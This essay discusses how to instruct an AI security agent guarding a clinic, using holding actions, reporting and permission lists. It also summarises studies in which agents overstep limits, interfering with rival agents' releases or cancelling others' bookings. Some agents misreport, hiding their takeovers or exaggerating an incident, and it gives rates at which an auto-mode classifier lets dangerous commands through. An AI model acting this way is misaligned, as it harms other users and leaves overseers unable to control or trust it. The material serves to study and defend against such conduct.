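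A direct test would give the same agent the clinic's closed text on some nights and the open text on others, with the same response authority each time. Some nights would include a listed attack, some the supplier's copying, and some only the administrator's migration. Researchers would count the threats the agent missed separately from the harmless work it stopped. They could then repeat the test with a different response authority to see whether the permitted actions matter more than the wording.

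Such a test would need many harmless nights. Suppose the agent wrongly locks out the administrator on 5% of migration nights with one text and 10% with the other. The researchers would need about 430 migration nights with each text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A simulation could easily provide that many, but 28 or 59 tasks would be far too few.

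## Acting on listed threats and reporting the rest

The manager can combine the two kinds of instruction. An open-ended goal prompts an agent to notice threats nobody listed, and a list of permitted actions limits what it does about them. The manager can therefore name the losses to prevent, leave their causes open, list the few things the agent may do alone, and have it report everything else. For the clinic, that might look like this:

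> Whatever the cause, keep patients' private information from getting out, keep the clinic able to see patients, and keep records from being lost or altered. If a program is encrypting files in place, stop it. If somebody logs in with a password we have reported stolen, lock that account. If you suspect any other threat, you may pause an outside account's bulk downloads for an hour, leaving booking on, and keep old backups from expiring for three days. You may do each of these once without asking. Message me about what you saw and did, and wait for an answer before you do more. If I don't answer within 15 minutes, call the administrator, then the senior doctor. Nobody else can give you permission.

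The losses follow Young and Leveson's method, with "or altered" added to cover a missing allergy. The agent uses them to decide what to look for, but they don't authorize any action. The second paragraph gives a full response to two listed threats. The third allows holding actions, which are small, reversible steps that limit the harm while a person decides.

The supplier starts copying 6,000 appointment records an hour, which matches neither listed threat. But private information may be leaking, so the agent pauses the supplier's bulk downloads and messages the manager. Patients can still book, and if the contract allows the export, the supplier has been delayed by an hour at most.

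On the night of the migration, the agent sees the database moving to an unfamiliar machine while the backups are paused. The administrator's account isn't an outside one, so the agent isn't allowed to interrupt the transfer. It keeps the old backups from expiring, which does no harm, and messages the manager. After 15 minutes without an answer, it calls the administrator, who explains, and the migration finishes. The phrase "where they are stored" also matters, because migration software may encrypt the copy it sends, and an agent looking for any encryption might stop the migration.

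The same restraint would be a mistake if a thief were using the administrator's password and nobody had reported it stolen. The thief could copy the whole database while the agent waited for an answer. The manager could add a holding action for staff accounts, but that would interrupt real migrations. The combined instruction doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets the manager settle it in advance so the agent doesn't have to do so during a transfer.

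### Sentries and fail-safe defaults

The US military gives its sentries similar instructions. Marine recruits memorize eleven general orders. The first puts the sentry in charge of the post and all government property in view, without listing possible threats. Other orders list responses, such as giving the alarm in case of fire or disorder. The ninth requires the sentry to call a superior "in any case not covered by instructions". The Army has condensed its orders to three, and one of them still requires sentries to report anything their instructions don't cover.

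Two of the other orders address problems that agents also have. Sentries take orders only from their commanding officer and the officers and noncommissioned officers of the guard, whereas Ash, the agent that wiped its own mail setup, had permission from someone who wasn't its owner. Sentries also leave their post only when properly relieved, whereas an agent whose timer runs out on a Friday evening leaves the backups unwatched. But the orders depend on a superior being on duty to take the call, and a small clinic has nobody there at night.

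For the agent's own actions, the clinic's instruction follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They argue that if a rule that should grant access is missing, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody fixes the mistake. But if the missing rule should have denied access, the system lets the wrong person in, and nobody may notice.

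Similarly, if the manager leaves an action the agent needs off the list of permitted actions, the agent asks for it. If the manager lists forbidden actions instead and misses one, the manager might not notice until the agent has locked out an administrator.

The principle works less well for events, because blocking every unapproved one would also stop the migration. Under the combined instruction, the agent therefore doesn't take unlisted actions, but it lets unlisted events continue, subject to the holding actions, and reports them.

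### Where reporting fails

If nobody answers, the pause ends after an hour and the supplier's downloads resume, because the agent may use the pause only once. The manager could let the agent renew it until somebody replies, but a harmless export might then stay blocked all weekend. Either choice can be reasonable, but the manager has to make it. OpenAI told models in its October 2025 Model Spec to default to inaction when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. That default suits an assistant whose main risk is doing harm, but it is less clearly safe for a guard, which may let a theft continue by doing nothing.

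Some threats also cause harm before people can respond. At 6,000 records an hour, the supplier could copy 1,500 in the 15 minutes before the agent makes its first phone call. Ransomware could do far worse damage in that time. A full response is worth listing in advance when the harm is serious, can occur before anyone answers, and has signs the agent can recognize reliably. Ransomware encrypting files in place meets these conditions better than an unusual download does.

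Reports can also become too numerous to read carefully. Real threats are rare, so most reports will be false alarms even if the agent is accurate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people handle frequent approval requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and approve or refuse the agent's commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

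The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. But ordinary users also approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, however, so people may examine a few substantial decisions better than many small ones. The clinic's agent could put minor oddities in a weekly summary and message the manager immediately only when it has used a holding action or needs a decision.

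Waiting sometimes does more harm than acting. Suppose a sensor detects water in the server room at 3 a.m. and nobody picks up the phone. Shutting the servers down would save the disks, but the manager didn't list that action. The manager could add a narrow entry: "If there is water or fire in the server room, shut the servers down." This is safer than adding "If nobody answers and a loss is about to happen, do whatever is necessary," because an agent that had mistaken the migration for ransomware would think that clause applied. The manager won't think of every such emergency, so an agent limited to narrow entries will fail to prevent some losses that a bolder one would prevent. Giving the agent more people to call would reduce those losses.

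### Holding actions and full authority

A holding action is useful because it does little harm if the agent is wrong. Suppose the theft of the appointment records would cost the clinic $50,000. Pausing the downloads costs $100 and prevents 80% of the loss, because somebody answers before the pause ends but a few records have already gone. Cutting the supplier off costs $4,000 in missed bookings and prevents the whole loss. Assume that if the agent only reports the copying, nobody reads the report in time. The expected costs depend on the chance that the copying is theft.

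| Chance of theft | Report only | Pause downloads | Cut the supplier off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $200 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $600 | $4,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $2,100 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $5,100 | $4,000 |

The pause prevents more than its $100 cost in expected loss whenever the chance of theft is above 0.25%. Cutting the supplier off costs $3,900 more than the pause and prevents another $10,000 of loss if the theft is real, so it is worth the extra cost only if the chance of theft is above 39%. An agent whose alarms are right 5% of the time should therefore pause the downloads and let the manager decide whether to cut the supplier off.

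These prices are invented, and the comparison depends on the pause being as cheap as assumed. If the scheduling software can't separate downloads from booking, the pause costs about as much as cutting the supplier off. The harm from a given step also depends on the event. An hour's pause hardly affects an export, but it could leave a half-finished migration with new appointments split between servers.

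OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar guidance on side effects. Models should minimize irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches, keep their actions proportionate to the objective and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI leaves models to weigh these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. The clinic's instruction leaves the agent less to decide, because the manager has already chosen which steps are small enough.

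### When permissions reach further than the assignment

The clinic's agent has tools that can lock any account, and the written instruction does not disable them. It therefore matters whether agents stay within an assignment they are able to exceed.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents running the same model. Each agent had to get a software release through a shared system before a deadline. Each had a written assignment to handle only its release, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other agent's. Nobody told the agents to interfere or tried to trick them.

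Kanchi varied three things and kept the tools and permissions the same. The reward depended either on an agent's own result or on beating the other agent. The list of possible actions shown to the agent either included interfering with the other agent's release or left it out. The prompt either stated what interfering would achieve or omitted it. Three models ran 52 episodes under each combination. The table gives the number of episodes in which an agent interfered.

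| Reward | Interference on the list? | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The first row combines four conditions, each with no interference in 52 episodes. Agents had the tools to interfere in all four, so they rarely took an action that nobody had suggested. They could still interfere, though. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of these conditions, and in a smaller test it interfered in one of ten episodes even though the action wasn't on the list.

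The clinic's agent has no rival, so the competitive results are less relevant to it than the effect of the list. A menu that includes "Lock the administrator's account (stops the transfer)" could lead the agent to consider an action it otherwise wouldn't have.

The newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes, including 20 under a condition in which Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered nine times out of ten. But about 88% of the reasons they gave for declining concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% concerned whose job it was. This is less reassuring for an agent that protects something, because concern about harm could lead it to exceed its assignment if it believes that locking out the administrator will prevent a theft.

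Kanchi also tested ways to enforce the assignment. In a second environment, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a slot that each needed to finish in time. With no enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of Sonnet 4.5's episodes and 14 of DeepSeek's. A simple program that refused any action on the other agent's incident eliminated the interference and these missed deadlines for both models. A model that judged each action beforehand also blocked all the interference.

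Neither defense caught an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the slot. In one episode, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. The clinic's agent could likewise overstate its suspicions in a message and lead someone to halt a harmless migration.

### Reporting without waiting

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary kind of overreach. Agents were given a task that needed a resource another task was already using, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. The benchmark has 268 such conflicts, and the researchers tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three harnesses.

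In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. In one run, an agent had to book a room for eight and found that a team's recurring meeting had taken the only suitable one. The agent canceled the team's meeting, booked the room, sent the invitations and told the user only that the client meeting was set.

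A second version of the test added a sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads, which lowered the rate only to 38.2%. A third version told agents they could stop local programs if necessary, which raised the rate by about six points. The added sentences had little effect on how often agents recognized the conflict and mainly changed what they did next.

In the runs where an agent reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% and stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4%. The clinic's instruction therefore includes "wait for an answer before you do more", although Xie and colleagues didn't test that wording. In 31.9% of the deliberate takeovers they audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

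Some agents also described disruptive steps as minor. One paused another task's programs to free up the processor and resumed them later. It called this "less destructive", though the other task still lost the time. The researchers don't estimate how common such cases are, but the cases are a good reason for the manager to decide which steps count as holding actions.

Xie and colleagues built every case around a conflict and call the benchmark a stress test, so 44.5% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Their polite request to avoid affecting other work was also much vaguer than a list of permitted actions. The results still suggest that the clinic shouldn't rely on wording alone. Instead of full administrator rights, whoever sets up the agent could give it a tool that can only pause an outside account's downloads for one hour. A log the agent can't edit would show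 the manager what it did.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code already uses the combined design on a large scale. It originally asked users to approve each risky step, but in auto mode a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits within the user's project. For almost everything else, the classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover kinds of action such as mass deletion, switching off logs, or changing jobs the agent didn't create. It then looks for a listed exception, and finally decides whether the user authorized this particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion.

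The rules are a list, but the classifier uses judgment to apply them. It considers what a command would do, so an agent can't get a deletion through by hiding it inside a script. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a command it would otherwise block.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs toward blocking, and a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

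| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

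The miss rate depends heavily on the test. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. But besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test of 128 scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas some of the stress test's prompts were deliberately broad or involved high-impact shared systems. None of these rates can predict how well such a check would work at the clinic.

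A permitted action can also have effects nobody asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One deployed a project but overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but deleted three tables. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver what changed. In the database case, the approver could see that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. At the clinic, the manager might list "run the storage clean-up" without knowing that it deletes old backups.

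When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the software shuts it down. That is reasonable for a coding task, which can wait until someone is available. For an agent working as a guard, it would be better to remove its power to act but let it keep watching and sending messages.

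### Who checks the whole system

A rule to report anything unlisted helps only if some agent notices the problem. That is less certain when one agent runs the clinic's backups and another manages storage. Each could do its job correctly while a paused nightly backup and the two-day limit together leave the clinic with no backup.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the results showed which goal the agents favored. The researchers ran each arrangement about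 30 times per model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A manager therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the team did on another task.

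Team members tested the finished program less often, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix those they found. These differences explained most of the gap in the sepsis task, but their role was much less clear in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people's tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others are present.

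The researchers then tried several remedies. In the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across models. Having the project manager write a safety specification first raised it by about 15 points, and doing both raised it by about 32. The specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious, but it hardly changed how often they tested the program or discovered harm. Across both tasks, the combination was the most reliable remedy.

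Neither telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety nor requiring programmers to pass any safety concern to the project manager closed the gap in the sepsis task. The clinic's combined instruction could have the same problem as the reporting requirement, because it also relies on agents to pass concerns upward. The clinic's manager should give every agent the list of losses and give one agent the job of checking whether the clinic as a whole is close to any of the three.

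The safety lead in the experiment could change any file. Giving a lead agent at the clinic that much authority would bring back the danger of overreach. It could instead be allowed to inspect everything but take only the same few actions as the other agents. Nobody has tested whether a lead that can only inspect and report would help as much. All the models in this study were also Anthropic's.

### Why AI companies mix rules and judgment

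Anthropic and OpenAI face a similar choice when they write general rules for their models, and both have published their reasons for mixing fixed limits with judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But it also says that rules can't anticipate every situation and can defeat their purpose when followed rigidly. Anthropic thinks rules make the most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to try to manipulate the model.

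Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to rules, but it also sets a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behavior the model should never engage in. Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, counts seven, including a ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's constitution also gives reasons for its rules. Anthropic believes that a model trained on an unexplained rule may learn the wrong general lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might conclude that its job is to protect itself from blame.

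OpenAI similarly has a small set of rules that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. It considers the instruction "be helpful and safe" insufficient even for a very capable model, because people disagree about what those words require and intelligence alone can't settle the matter. If that were the only rule, the model would also make all the decisions about what it requires, and people would have nothing specific to debate or correct.

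OpenAI's Model Spec opens with the company's own goals, which are meant to help interpret unclear rules and aren't instructions to the model. For example, OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. The agent can use the clinic's three losses in the same way, to decide whether an odd event is worth reporting, but they don't entitle it to do whatever would prevent a loss.

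The balance between acting and reporting can shift as models improve. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. The revision clarifies how a model should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction, and it drops most of the detailed guidance on style. A clinic could also give a proven agent more freedom over time, but it should start with tasks where mistakes would do little harm.

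The companies gave these reasons for their own designs, and neither document is evidence that a mixture works better for an agent guarding a clinic. Still, the reasons apply fairly well to a clinic. Locking an account by mistake is harmful, and a rule for when to lock one is easy to write, but nobody can write a rule for every event worth reporting.

### Revising the list

The manager can use every report of an unlisted event to improve the instruction. The agent should record what it saw and did, and the manager should add what the event turned out to be. If the supplier was stealing, the manager could add bulk copying by outside accounts to the listed threats, with a full response. If the contract allows a monthly export, the manager could record its date and size so that the agent doesn't report it again.

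The manager also has to make clear whether an approval applies once or from now on. Auto mode's classifier sometimes treated a single approval as standing permission, and the clinic's agent could do the same. Lasting exceptions should be narrow and have an end date, so that a supplier can't gradually expand what counts as normal.

When the manager adds a threat, the agent should also look for it in the old logs. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), researchers searched 16 AI-written code samples for four kinds of insecure code and got ten warnings, all false alarms. They suspected that the list was too short, so they expanded it and searched the same files again. The second search found a debugging tool that could let an attacker run any code on the server. Likewise, a month with no reported threats at the clinic may mean only that the list didn't include the ones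 that occurred.

An instruction may need revising for reasons other than unlisted threats. Anthropic treats a conflict between a specific guideline and its broader principles as a sign that the guideline needs to change. OpenAI revises the Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems it finds in testing, changes in policy and new capabilities. The clinic should likewise review the agent's instruction when it gets a new model or tool, even if nothing has gone wrong.

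Anyone, including the agent, should be able to propose a change, but the agent shouldn't approve one. Auto mode's block rules cover the agent's attempts to change its own permissions. At OpenAI, any employee can suggest a change to the Model Spec, and people from many departments approve the final version. At a small clinic, the manager could approve each change together with someone whose work it affects, such as a receptionist if the change could interrupt booking.

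Expanding what the agent may do requires more care than expanding what it watches for. A mistaken entry on the threat list produces a few needless messages, but a mistaken permission could close the clinic for a morning. People also shouldn't approve exceptions for their own accounts. The administrator can confirm that tonight's transfer is a migration, but a permanent rule to ignore the administrator's transfers would also protect a thief who had the administrator's password.
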